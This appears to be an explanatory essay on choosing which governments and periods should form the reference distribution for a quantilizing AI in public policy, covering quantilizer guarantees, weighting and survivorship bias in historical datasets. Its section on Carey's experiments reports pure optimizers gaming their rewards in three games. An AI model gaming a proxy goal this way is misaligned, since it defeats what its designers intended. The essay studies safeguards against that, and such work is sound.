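# Choosing which governments, periods and decision-makers an AI should take as its reference for public policy

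## What a reference distribution of policy is and how its members change the result

A reference distribution is a probability distribution over policies, built from what humans have chosen or would choose, from which an AI system draws its options. The idea comes from AI safety research, where researchers use it to limit the damage a capable system can do when its designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. Technical papers call it the base distribution and mostly discuss it for robots, games and chatbots. Applied to government, it would give each possible tax, budget, law or treaty the probability that a government of the relevant kind would adopt it in the situation at hand. Somebody has to decide which governments are relevant, and the safety of the system depends on that decision.

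Nobody has built such a catalogue. The evidence on how to build one consists of a little mathematics, a few experiments with computer games, and much older work in comparative history, political science and political philosophy that was mostly about other questions.

### An AI with a slightly wrong goal

Parliaments set tax rates and public spending every year or so, with far more economic data and petitions than a few hundred people can absorb. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) argue that an AI could use all of this information, whereas representatives make educated guesses. They also warn that AI systems are brittle, that a single bad action could outweigh the gains from all the good ones, and that a deceptive machine is harder to hold to account than a minister.

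Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own remedy is to prove that a near-optimal decision rule exists whenever the AI's model of society is accurate enough. They count an AI as aligned if it always takes the actions that maximize society's expected welfare, with future welfare discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period and an allowed shortfall of a tenth of the whole range of possible welfare, their formula requires a model error below roughly 8 billionths for every state of society and every action. The error is measured as KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. No economic model is close to that accurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge the practical difficulty and propose a weaker safeguard, a veto on actions that might lead to a state from which even the best later decisions could not achieve a satisfactory outcome, but this veto still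 depends on a forecast of what each action will do.

Even accurate forecasts would not be enough, because a learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that high-level human goals are hard to express that way. The AI instead gets a proxy goal, a measurable objective that captures only part of what people care about. For a finance ministry, this might be a blend of growth, employment and life expectancy over ten years. That blend would not measure harm a policy does elsewhere, such as to the independence of the courts.

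How much a small error in the AI's goal matters depends on which policies it affects. If the AI's score for every policy is within ε of the true value, the policy it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI may underrate the best policy by up to ε and overrate its own pick by up to ε. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, gives this proof and explains its limit. People can check the error only on the examples they have tested, and an error that looks small there may be much larger for the policies that an optimizer ends up reaching.

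There is reason to expect the error to grow in exactly those places. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda on AI alignment, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only a few of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If the proxy goal omits public debt in thirty years, the AI will prefer a policy that slightly raises growth in year nine, even if it wrecks the public finances in year eleven. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models the strength of optimization as an adjustable parameter. At zero, each state of the world is as likely as it was before the AI acted. As the parameter increases, probability concentrates on the states that the AI's own value function rates highly. Everything that follows here is an attempt to hold the parameter at a known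 value.

### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means choosing a good option without searching for the best one, so that errors in the goal do less damage. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and stops after painting one, rather than covering the galaxy in pink cars to make sure it has succeeded. Many AI systems of the mid-2010s were mild optimizers by default, as Taylor et al. observed, because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, so this protection fades as systems improve.

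Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that clears some threshold, is a poor way to build in mildness here, because a threshold excludes bad solutions but not extreme ones. Taylor et al. imagine an AI that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it thinks of might be to make as many as physics allows, which would pass. In government, an instruction to keep unemployment below 4% with high probability would allow mass conscription as well as a sensible labour-market reform. Arbital adds that a satisficer able to modify itself could replace itself with a full maximizer, since a maximizer would also clear the threshold.

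### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule in a paper written in 2015 and presented at a workshop in 2016. Her agent, which she called a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a reference distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

If the reference distribution contains 1,000 equally likely budgets and q is 0.1, the quantilizer ranks the budgets by the proxy goal and picks one at random from the top 100. Each of those 100 budgets' chance of being picked rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. When the budgets are not equally likely, the quantilizer goes down the ranking until their probabilities add up to q, then picks among those budgets in proportion to their original probabilities. If the last budget would take the total past q, only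 the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

The fraction q sets how hard the AI optimizes. At q = 1, the AI imitates the reference distribution and ignores its goal. As q shrinks towards zero, the AI approaches a pure optimizer, but it can still choose only policies in the catalogue, because a policy with zero probability in the reference distribution can never be drawn.

Best-of-N sampling, a widely used method, is similar to this procedure. A language model writes N candidate answers, and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. An answer can only be picked if it is among the N candidates, so no answer comes out more than N times as often as the language model alone would have produced it. Best-of-10 therefore obeys the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026)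 proves that the method is statistically optimal when the user tunes N properly and measures success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. If N is too large, the method increasingly picks answers that exploit flaws in the scoring model. The paper proposes a variant that penalizes answers the language model would seldom produce, and proves that its performance does not decay as N grows. Developers apply a related constraint during training by penalizing language models for departing from a "base policy". However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this constraint can fail in unprecedented situations when the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do.

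### The guarantee

Write D(a) for the probability of policy a under the reference distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. By construction the quantilizer divides the probabilities at the top of the ranking by q and sets the others to zero, so for every policy

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the unmeasured cost of policy a, which is zero or more. The quantilizer's expected unmeasured cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all policies. Replacing Q(a) by its upper limit gives

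Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected unmeasured harm of the reference distribution. On average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much unmeasured harm as a random draw from the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the same two figures.

The proof does not use the ranking, so the ceiling holds even if the proxy goal is badly mistaken or the AI's forecasts are wrong. It also holds without anyone knowing what the unmeasured costs are. This is a large advantage over the kind of guarantee that Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive, which fails if the model of society is slightly wrong. The builders do need to know that policies drawn from the reference distribution do little harm on average, which is a claim about human governments.

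Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under such a ceiling. In the proof, an adversary chooses which policies carry the hidden harm. If a strategy picks one policy 50 times as often as the reference distribution does, the adversary can put all the harm on that policy, and the strategy's expected harm is then 50 times the reference's. So to guarantee at most 10 times the reference's expected harm, a strategy must keep every policy within 10 times its reference probability. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by raising the top-ranked policies to 10 times their reference probability and dropping the rest.

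According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This matters a good deal for governments, which make decisions repeatedly. Suppose an AI quantilizes three annual budgets in a row, each with q = 0.1. Any sequence of three budgets can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. If the harms of the three budgets are separate and add up, the expected harm is still at most 10 times as great. If the harm comes from the combination, as when one budget cuts flood defences, the next cuts the insurance fund and the third cuts the emergency services, the expected harm can be up to 1,000 times as great. The AI could instead quantilize the three-year programme as a single choice, which restores the limit of 10 but leaves less room for improvement in each year.

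### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what has to be true of the reference distribution and of the hidden part of the goal. Carey writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the explicit reward, which the designers specified, and I is the implicit reward, which they left out. The implicit reward can be negative (unmeasured harm) or positive (unmeasured benefit).

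The first requirement is adequate demonstrations. Carey calls a reference distribution k-adequate if the average of I over it is no lower than −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a danger if the teacher's own conduct mostly avoids it. For example, a government can safely leave "do not provoke a famine" out of the AI's goal if the governments in the reference distribution rarely provoked famines. If the distribution is k-adequate and I is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

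This formula also shows why neither extreme of q is usually right. In an invented example with k at 0.5, imitation has a proxy score of 10 and a guaranteed value of 9.5. With q at 0.1, the proxy score rises to 20 and the deduction to 5, so the guarantee is 15. With q at 0.01, the proxy score rises only to 24 while the deduction rises to 50, so the guarantee falls to −26. If the proxy score hardly varies between policies, plain imitation gives the highest guarantee.

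The guarantee weakens if policies can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. If hidden benefits can reach c, the designers must subtract a further c·(1 − q)/q from the guarantee, which is nine times c when q is 0.1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, quantilization guarantees nothing, and Carey proves that only exact imitation gives any guarantee. If harms have a limit and benefits have none, either imitation or optimization gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer. For example, half the policies in a reference distribution might carry a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, so that the average hidden value is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly better on the proxy goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 discards the beneficial half and loses 100 every time.

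Public policy is probably one of the awkward cases. A school system benefits a country in ways that growth figures don't measure, so an AI that ranks policies by growth may discard the ones that produced those benefits. The limit on harm alone still holds. In the example, the reference distribution's average harm, counting no benefits, is 50 and the quantilizer's is 100, which is exactly the factor of 2 that q = 0.5 allows. But there is no longer any assurance that the AI's policies are good on balance, so a builder can still promise a limit on the rate of disasters but should not promise much more.

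Carey also tested the method in three computer games, altered so that the AI's reward differed from the score that counted. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the finish quickly, but the reward was based on how far right the car was. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward and stay up, but the reward was based on how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the reward was the ordinary game score, while the score that counted included a hidden penalty for the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers and letting it bounce there indefinitely. The reference distributions came from recorded human play, with 901 runs for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

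The pure optimizers gamed all three games. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned over until it fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q at 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true of the optimizers but mostly untrue of the imitators. The results also don't follow the theory closely, since quantilizers beat the optimizers even in games where the theory offered no guarantee, and did worse than imitation in Video Pinball, the only game where it did. Carey suggests a likely cause, which is that the quantilizers learned from a finite set of recorded runs, with small neural networks, and could only approximate the distribution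 that the theorems describe. These experiments date from 2019, used tiny models, and are best read as history. They still show that an imperfect copy of a reference distribution can eliminate the whole advantage over imitation, and a catalogue of the world's policies would be a very imperfect copy.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among the ways to limit optimization, but describes them as unlikely to be worthwhile as a general safeguard, because they restrict all of the AI's planning and execution and so significantly reduce its performance. That seems right for a coding assistant, but a government loses little by getting a good budget instead of the best conceivable one, and it can lose a great deal from one ruinous budget. The case for mild optimization is strongest where mistakes are large and hard to reverse, as they are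 in a fair share of public policy.

### Why membership matters

A ceiling of ten times the reference's harm is useful only if the reference itself does little harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares the method to picking an apple from a heap. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any particular apple. The essay then asks where such trusted heaps come from. Taylor et al. consider finding a suitable distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from it has to be safe, yet a random draw from its top 1% has to be good enough to solve the task. MIRI also acknowledges in its announcement that the method "depends strongly" on how its builders specify the distribution.

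For policy, the builders will assemble the distribution from groups: these countries, those centuries. Call the groups 1 to n. Group i has its own distribution of policies, Dᵢ, and a weight wᵢ, the share of the reference distribution that the builders give to it. The weights add up to 1, and the whole is the weighted mixture

D(a) = w₁·D₁(a) + w₂·D₂(a) + … + wₙ·Dₙ(a).

Rates of disaster combine in the same way. If a fraction rᵢ of group i's policies are disastrous, the mixture's rate is the sum of wᵢ·rᵢ, and a quantilizer's rate is at most that sum divided by q.

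In an invented example, group A has 90% of the weight and 0.1% of its policies are disastrous, while group B has 10% of the weight and 2% of its policies are disastrous. Group A contributes 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% to the mixture's rate of disastrous policies and group B contributes 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, for a total of 0.29%. Dividing by q = 0.1 gives a ceiling of 2.9%, or at most about one disaster in every 34 decisions. Group B accounts for 0.2/0.29, or 69%, of that risk, although it has only a tenth of the weight.

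| Weight of group B | Disaster rate of the mixture | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Group B's share of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.29% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 10.5% | 95% |

The AI would reach this ceiling only if every disastrous policy ranked in the top tenth on the proxy goal. If disastrous policies score low on the proxy goal, the actual rate of disasters could be lower than the reference's. But builders who could rely on such low scores would have little need for the safeguard.

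A group's weight is also a poor guide to how often the AI will follow it. Suppose the proxy goal is growth, and group B's governments pursued only growth. All of their policies might then outrank all of group A's. Since group B makes up exactly a tenth of the mixture, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would in that case draw every policy from group B. The quantilizer's disaster rate would be 2%, which is under the ceiling of 2.9% but twenty times the rate of group A's governments alone.

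Dropping group B lowers the ceiling from 2.9% to 1%, but it also removes any good policy that only group B has tried. Suppose group B adopts an excellent health measure 5% of the time and group A never does. The measure then has a probability of 0.5% in the mixture, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise that to 5%. Without group B, the probability is zero whatever the value of q. Arbital raises a related worry that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable on present trends. A narrow reference distribution makes more of those outcomes improbable or impossible.

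The builders could also lower the ceiling without excluding group B. If they kept group B at 10% and raised q from 0.1 to 0.29, the ceiling would be the same 1%, since 0.29% divided by 0.29 is 1%. The AI would then choose from the top 29% of policies and so do less well on its goal, and it would pick the health measure at most 1.7% of the time. Whether this is better than excluding group B depends on how much group B knows that group A does not, which can't be worked out mathematically. Builders can settle it only by looking at actual governments, and at four things in particular. The first is the kind of regime, and whether to include the decrees of dictatorships alongside the statutes of democracies. The second is the period, since a catalogue of the last fifty years would hold very different policies from one of the last five thousand. The third is who counts as the decision-maker: the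 rulers who signed a policy, the officials who drafted it, or the citizens who lived under it and might have chosen something else. The fourth is the tradition of government, which a builder may choose without noticing by starting from the most accessible archives.

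## Deciding what counts as a polity and what counts as a policy choice

Before builders can compare regimes or periods, they need a list of governments and a rule for what counts as one policy. Statisticians call the list a sampling frame and the thing they count the unit of observation. Scholars have compiled several lists of polities, meaning politically organized communities such as states, empires, city-states and confederations, and a few collections of laws. They made these to study wars, the growth of empires or which issues parliaments attend to. A builder who uses one of the lists also adopts its rules for what to include.

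### A law, a decision, a year or a reign

The smallest practical unit is a single law or decision. Researchers at the US Policy Agendas Project build one dataset from articles in an almanac of Congress, and they split any article that covers several bills so that each record describes one legislative initiative. A builder could instead count each year of a country's rules as one unit, or each whole reign or regime.

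The unit used to count constitutions affects how much weight each country gets. *Characteristics of National Constitutions* (Elkins and Ginsburg, 2025) distinguishes a constitutional event, which is any adoption, amendment, suspension or reinstatement, from a constitutional system, which is the whole period a constitution stays in force. It also copies each event's contents into every year for which they remained valid. Suppose one country keeps the same constitution for a century while its neighbour adopts a new one every ten years. Counting events favours governments that keep changing their rules, so the neighbour gets ten of the eleven entries, or 91% of the weight. Counting years gives each country half, because a constitution gets more weight the longer it lasts.

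Counting events also leaves out decisions to do nothing. A cabinet that chooses not to intervene in a banking panic passes no law, so its choice has zero probability in a catalogue of laws, and a quantilizer could never pick it. This is a serious flaw in a safety device, because leaving things alone is often the least dangerous option. Counting years includes these decisions, because each year is recorded even if nothing changes.

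The unit also affects how dangerous a reference distribution looks. Suppose one regime in 20 causes a disaster, always through a single one of the 1,000 laws it passes. The disaster rate is then 5% per regime but only 0.005% per law. With q at 0.1, the ceilings are 50% per regime and 0.05% per law. The second ceiling looks much safer, but an AI that passes 1,000 laws at that rate can cause 0.5 disasters on average, the same expected number as one regime at the 50% ceiling.

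The unit of choice matters when the harm comes from a combination of laws. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no choices on matters such as taxes, pensions and health care. Half of all governments are generous on all ten and pay for it with high taxes, and the other half are frugal on all ten. Each choice, taken alone, is a coin toss, so an AI that makes the ten choices separately will match one of the two real programmes only 2 times in 1,024, or about 0.2%. Otherwise it produces a programme that no government pursued, which might combine generous spending with low taxes and end in a debt crisis. This happens even at q = 1, when the AI only imitates.

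The AI could avoid this by drawing each choice from what governments did after making the same earlier choices. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices would then give each complete programme the same probability it has among real governments. But twenty yes-or-no choices have more than a million possible combinations, and a catalogue of a few thousand governments would have no examples of nearly all of them.

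Whole regimes have the opposite faults. Their combinations of policies did occur, but there are few regimes, and an AI that samples complete reigns cannot include a king's canals without also including his purges. The best compromise is probably a package of related measures that a government adopted over a few years, although none of the main datasets uses this unit. A package keeps taxes and spending together and is small enough that many examples exist.

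Builders should be wary of units that don't correspond to any government. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) uses fixed geographical areas as its units and averages polities that shared an area at the same date. This is sensible for tracing long trends. In a catalogue of policies, however, averaging a state that had a legal code with one that didn't would produce an intermediate value that neither government chose.

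### The main lists of polities

Seshat, a databank of past societies founded in 2011, defines "polity" most broadly. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) counts any independent political unit, from a village to an empire. Since Seshat's researchers could not cover every polity at once, they divided the world into ten regions and chose three natural areas in each, such as a river basin or an island. They picked one area where centralized societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. In Europe, these are Latium (early), Iceland (late) and the Paris Basin (intermediate). The researchers then listed the polities that held each area over time, so the list for Upper Egypt includes the Achaemenid Empire of Persia, which claimed the area from 525 BCE. Seshat's *Beyond the World Sample 30* lists five areas added later (Southern Mesopotamia,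 Galilee, Crete, the Middle Ganga and the Basin of Mexico) and gives the eventual aim as covering the whole inhabited world.

This design maximizes variety and was not meant to show how common each kind of government was, so the share of Seshat polities with some institution can't be read as the share of all past polities that had it. The counting rules distort the shares further. Turchin and colleagues explain that the databank omits polities that held an area only between two century marks, so a realm that lasted from 1210 to 1290 does not appear. The researchers generally split long-lived polities into phases of at most three centuries, which makes the Ptolemaic Kingdom of Egypt two entries. Where many villages or small chiefdoms shared an area, they coded one generic "quasi-polity" for all of them, so a hundred village governments can count as a single entry.

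Seshat's 2020 release covered 374 polities and 136 variables. *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, by François, Chalstrey and colleagues, describes its successor, and Seshat's *Data* page lists Polaris-2026 as the current snapshot. Seshat's live databank lists 862 polities, though many are only partly coded. By Seshat's own counts, its social complexity variables cover 619 polities and its warfare variables cover 377.

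Very little of this is policy. Most variables in the codebook, Seshat's *Variable Hierarchy*, record whether a polity had things such as a formal legal code, professional judges, roads, promotion by merit or war elephants. A builder can learn from them that a kingdom had courts but not what the courts enforced. The variables closest to policy are those on religion, which cover limits on public worship, pressure to convert and taxes that depend on a person's faith. Seshat's researchers have also coded the consequences of crises, such as civil war or population collapse, for 153 polities. These could help a builder estimate how often governments ended in disaster, but they are outcomes rather than policy choices.

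Cliopatria, a database of historical borders from the same project, is larger and records even less about government. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) defines a polity as a political unit independent of higher authority. It includes only polities that covered at least 5,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years, with rare exceptions such as the Vatican and Singapore. The database held over 1,600 entities at publication, and Seshat's *Cliopatria polity borders dataset* page now gives the total as over 1,800, from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE. Each record consists of a name, dates, borders and an area, and some also link to the matching Seshat entry. The database is a good sampling frame, but a builder would have to find the policies elsewhere.

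To identify the states of the last two centuries, many political scientists use the list in the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024). Before 1920, a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. After 1920, it had to belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers. The project wanted states big enough to matter in world politics, and it relied on Britain and France because most other governments followed their lead on recognition. Neither reason concerns whether a state's taxes or hospitals are worth learning from. By the project's own account, raising the population minimum to one million would have removed Greece from 1830 to 1845, and Paraguay and Uruguay for the whole period up to 1919.

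*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* criticizes these rules for excluding entire state systems outside the European diplomatic network. Its alternative criteria add 100 cases, for a total of 363 states. Changing the list of states also affects estimates of harm. In *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, Gleditsch (2004) found that using a revised list of states added wars. Builders who estimate how often governments start wars would need to revise the lists of states and wars together.

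The Correlates of War Project also made exceptions by hand. It left out India in the 1920s and 1930s, despite India's membership in the League, and the puppet states of Slovakia and Manchukuo, because they did not control their own foreign policy. It included Nepal, which no major power had recognized, because almost all observers considered it independent. *Visualizing Colonial Regimes* (2026) describes a dataset that instead treats colonies as political units in their own right, with over 29,000 yearly observations from 1900 to 2025. Both approaches are useful for studying policy, since a salt tax can be listed under the colony that had to live with it or the empire that decided it. But if colonies are listed separately, a single order from an imperial ministry to thirty colonies would look like the independent judgement of thirty governments.

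Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, considers the half-million floor arbitrary for earlier periods, when states were often much smaller. Kemp's own list has over 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that impose rules on a territory's population and extract resources from it by coercion. To qualify, a state needed an apparatus formally able to impose rules, institutions that worked without a charismatic ruler, and continuous control of territory beyond a single city. Kemp also weighed how far experts agreed. The list excludes city-states, non-state polities and 30 named cases whose statehood or dates were too doubtful, including the Maya, Elam, the Papal States and the Venetian Empire.

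MOROS records only when states began and ended, not what they did. Its definition is defensible for studying collapse, since states are easier to date than "societies" or "civilizations". But if that definition framed a reference distribution, every government included would be one that raised revenue by force over a wide territory, and any policy known only from self-governing cities or stateless communities would have a probability of zero.

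### Records of what governments decided

The Comparative Agendas Project comes closer to a catalogue of policies. Its researchers collect laws, bills, speeches, hearings and court rulings, and sort them into 20 major topics and more than 200 subtopics. *Comparative Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) reports that the project covers over twenty countries. Most of the material is modern, but the Hungarian project has added the revolutionary legislation of 1848–49. It has also published a volume on policy under autocratic and hybrid regimes.

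The topic codes show which issues a government dealt with and when, but not what it did about them. A law that freezes rents and a law that lifts the freeze would both fall under housing, so a builder would have to go back to the texts and code what each law does.

Constitutional databases do record content. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *The Constitutional Chronology* lists more than 3,500 constitutional events since 1789 in independent states that existed for at least five years. A document qualifies if its text identifies it as a constitution, a basic law or the highest law, or if it establishes or suspends a branch of government. The project's *CCP Data* page offers a chronology through 2025 and a separate dataset on the contents of constitutions in more than 200 countries. In that dataset, Elkins and Ginsburg code many provisions, including whether a constitution bans slavery,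 grants a right to strike or sets up an anti-corruption commission.

These are real choices, but constitutions contain few of the everyday decisions a government makes, and governments often ignore their constitutions. *The comparative constitutional compliance database* compares constitutional rules with actual practice in 175 countries between 1900 and 2020. Builders need data like this because a tyranny with an admirable constitution would otherwise enter the reference distribution as an example of restrained government.

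Some collections cover a single field in more detail. *The EMN Country Factsheets Structured Dataset* (Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez, 2026) brings together official reports on migration measures in European countries. The paper contrasts these reports with indexes that score each country's migration policy and with DEMIG, a database of policy changes. An index is the least useful of these for a reference distribution, because an AI needs specific measures to copy and an index provides only scores.

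The lists that go back five thousand years contain almost no policies, and the collections of policies either begin in 1789 or later or cover only a few dozen countries. Builders who want to include older polities would have to extract those polities' decisions from historians' work, one polity at a time. Seshat suggests how much labour this would take. Its research assistants search the literature, and specialists on each polity check their coding. Its curated release held 47,400 records nine years after the project began, and most were simpler than a description of a policy.

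### One empire and twenty small states

After choosing a list and a unit, the builders still have to assign weights. Suppose a world has one empire of 80 million people and twenty small states of 1 million each. Historians have 10,000 recorded decisions from this world, of which 3,000 come from the empire, 6,000 from one small republic whose clerks kept thorough records, and 1,000 from the other nineteen states combined. Suppose also that 1% of the empire's policies were disastrous, compared with 0.2% of the small states' policies.

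| Weighting | Empire | Republic of clerks | Other nineteen states | Disaster rate | Ceiling at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by polity | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| By population | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.84% | 8.4% |
| By recorded decisions | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.44% | 4.4% |

The same history gives a ceiling three and a half times as high under one weighting as under another.

Equal weight by polity treats each government as one attempt at governing. It preserves variety, which is useful to a builder if small states have tried things that empires never did. But the weights depend on how the list-makers separated one polity from another. If they had listed the empire as twenty provinces, its share would have risen from 5% to 50% without any change in policy. Real lists have this problem. Bennett and colleagues store both the British Empire of 1859 and the Holy Roman Empire of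 1305 as composites and as separate members, which in the British case include Great Britain, the British Raj and the Cape Colony. Seshat currently has 54 polities for Southern Europe and 7 for Central Africa, so equal weights would give Southern Europe almost eight times as much influence as Central Africa without any argument that it deserves more.

Weighting by population gives an empire of 80 million people the same total weight whether it is counted as one polity or split into provinces. It also has a moral appeal, because the people who live under a policy bear its burdens. But those 80 million people did not choose the emperor's policies. Four-fifths of the reference distribution would come from the habits of one court, and an AI working for a country of 1 million would learn mostly from a state eighty times as large. Population estimates are also uncertain for early periods. Turchin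 and colleagues report that experts put the population of Memphis, the largest city of Old Kingdom Egypt, at either 30,000 or 50,000.

Weighting by recorded decisions fits the mathematics most directly, because a quantilizer draws policies and each recorded policy would count once. It also needs no population estimates and no decision about whether an empire is one polity or many. In the example, though, it gives 60% of the weight to a state with 1% of the people, because that state kept good records. It would also give more weight to a parliament that passes five hundred narrow statutes than to one that puts the same rules into a single code.

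The builders could avoid the worst of this by first giving each polity a weight and then dividing that weight among its recorded decisions. The republic's 6,000 decisions would then describe it in fine detail without increasing its weight. The builders could weight each polity by the square root of its population, which gives the empire 31% in this example, compared with 5% under equal weighting and 80% under weighting by population. The division into polities would still affect the result, but less than under equal weighting. Listing the empire as twenty equal provinces would roughly double its total share, to 67%, whereas under equal weighting its share would rise about tenfold.

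## Correcting for states that failed and records that were lost

Builders can assign weights only to the governments on their list, which leaves out most governments that failed quickly or left no documents. Ignoring those governments is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted or left records. If the missing governments did worse than the listed ones, the true ceiling on a quantilizer's disasters is higher than the builders think.

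### States that did not last

Suppose that every year people found two states, one that will last 50 years and one that will last 300. After 300 years, 50 short-lived and 300 long-lived states will exist at any given time. A builder who looks only at the states that exist on one date will therefore find that 86% are long-lived, although only half of all the states ever founded were.

Suppose that 0.4% of the short-lived states' policies were disastrous, compared with 0.1% of the long-lived states' policies. If every state ever founded has equal weight, the disaster rate is 0.25% and the ceiling at q = 0.1 is 2.5%. In the snapshot, the rate is 0.14% and the ceiling is 1.4%.

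Counting each year of a country's rules as one unit gives more weight to governments that lasted longer, as a snapshot does. A snapshot is a fair sample of years of government, so it suits a builder who wants to know how often a year of government goes wrong, but not one who wants to know how often attempts at government fail.

The entry rules of the main lists, such as Cliopatria's 50-year minimum and Seshat's requirement that a polity span a century mark, exclude short-lived states more often than long-lived ones. A polity that lasted 50 years has an even chance of spanning a century mark, while one that lasted 300 always does. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) counts the Third Reich among the shortest-lived of 168 empires. If treated as a separate polity, it would fail both rules because it lasted only from 1933 to 1945. An estimate of how often governments cause catastrophes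 is of little use if it leaves out the Third Reich.

### How long states last

The size of the bias depends on how many states end early. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used dates for 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE (41 by Ciliberti's count). As Kemp summarizes the result, the risk of ending was constant, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The average lifespan was about 220 years.

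Ciliberti repeated the exercise with the larger list of 168 empires and again found a constant risk. The chance that an empire lasts at least t years fits the curve

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/298),

where 298 years is the average lifespan. The median is 210 years. A standard test found no significant departure from this curve, although, as Ciliberti notes, that does not prove the curve right. On these figures, about 15% of empires end within 50 years. If founders set up new empires at a steady rate, a snapshot would almost miss this group, which would make up only about 1% of the empires alive on a given date.

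Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result. They examined hundreds of premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and extractive institutions as possible causes. The main dataset was a version of MOROS, Kemp's list of state lifespans, with 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), 291 polities from Seshat showed a similar pattern. Washington State University reports that the pattern also held across world regions, including Europe, the early Americas and China.

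Leaving out short-lived states could by itself produce some of this rise. Suppose the true risk is constant, with an average lifespan of 220 years, and a list omits every state that began and ended between the same two century marks. About 20% of all states would end within their first 50 years, but only 6% of the listed states would. Of the listed states that reached 50, 16% would end in the next 50 years, and of those that reached 100, 20% would. The risk would seem to rise with age for a century only because of the rule for inclusion. This can't explain the whole finding, since Scheffer and colleagues found a rise that lasted twice as long, and MOROS has no century rule. But MOROS does exclude doubtful cases, and brief, obscure states are more likely to be doubtful.

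The studies also differ in what they count as an end. Ciliberti treats the Roman Empire as one entity but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp warns that an end date in MOROS can mark a full collapse, a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one dynasty with another. A builder therefore can't treat a state's risk of ending as its risk of disaster.

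### Records that did not survive

Most polities left too little evidence to appear on any list. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) estimates that the effective number of polities, weighted by area so that large ones count more, fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years. Cliopatria, the longest list, has about 1,800 entries for the whole period. Polities that kept written records, won their wars and ran a central administration are much more likely to be listed.

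A dispute about religion shows how badly such gaps can mislead. In a 2019 Nature paper, *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues examined whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies grow large or came only afterwards. They used Seshat records that, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021), covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They concluded that moralizing gods appeared only after societies reached about a million people.

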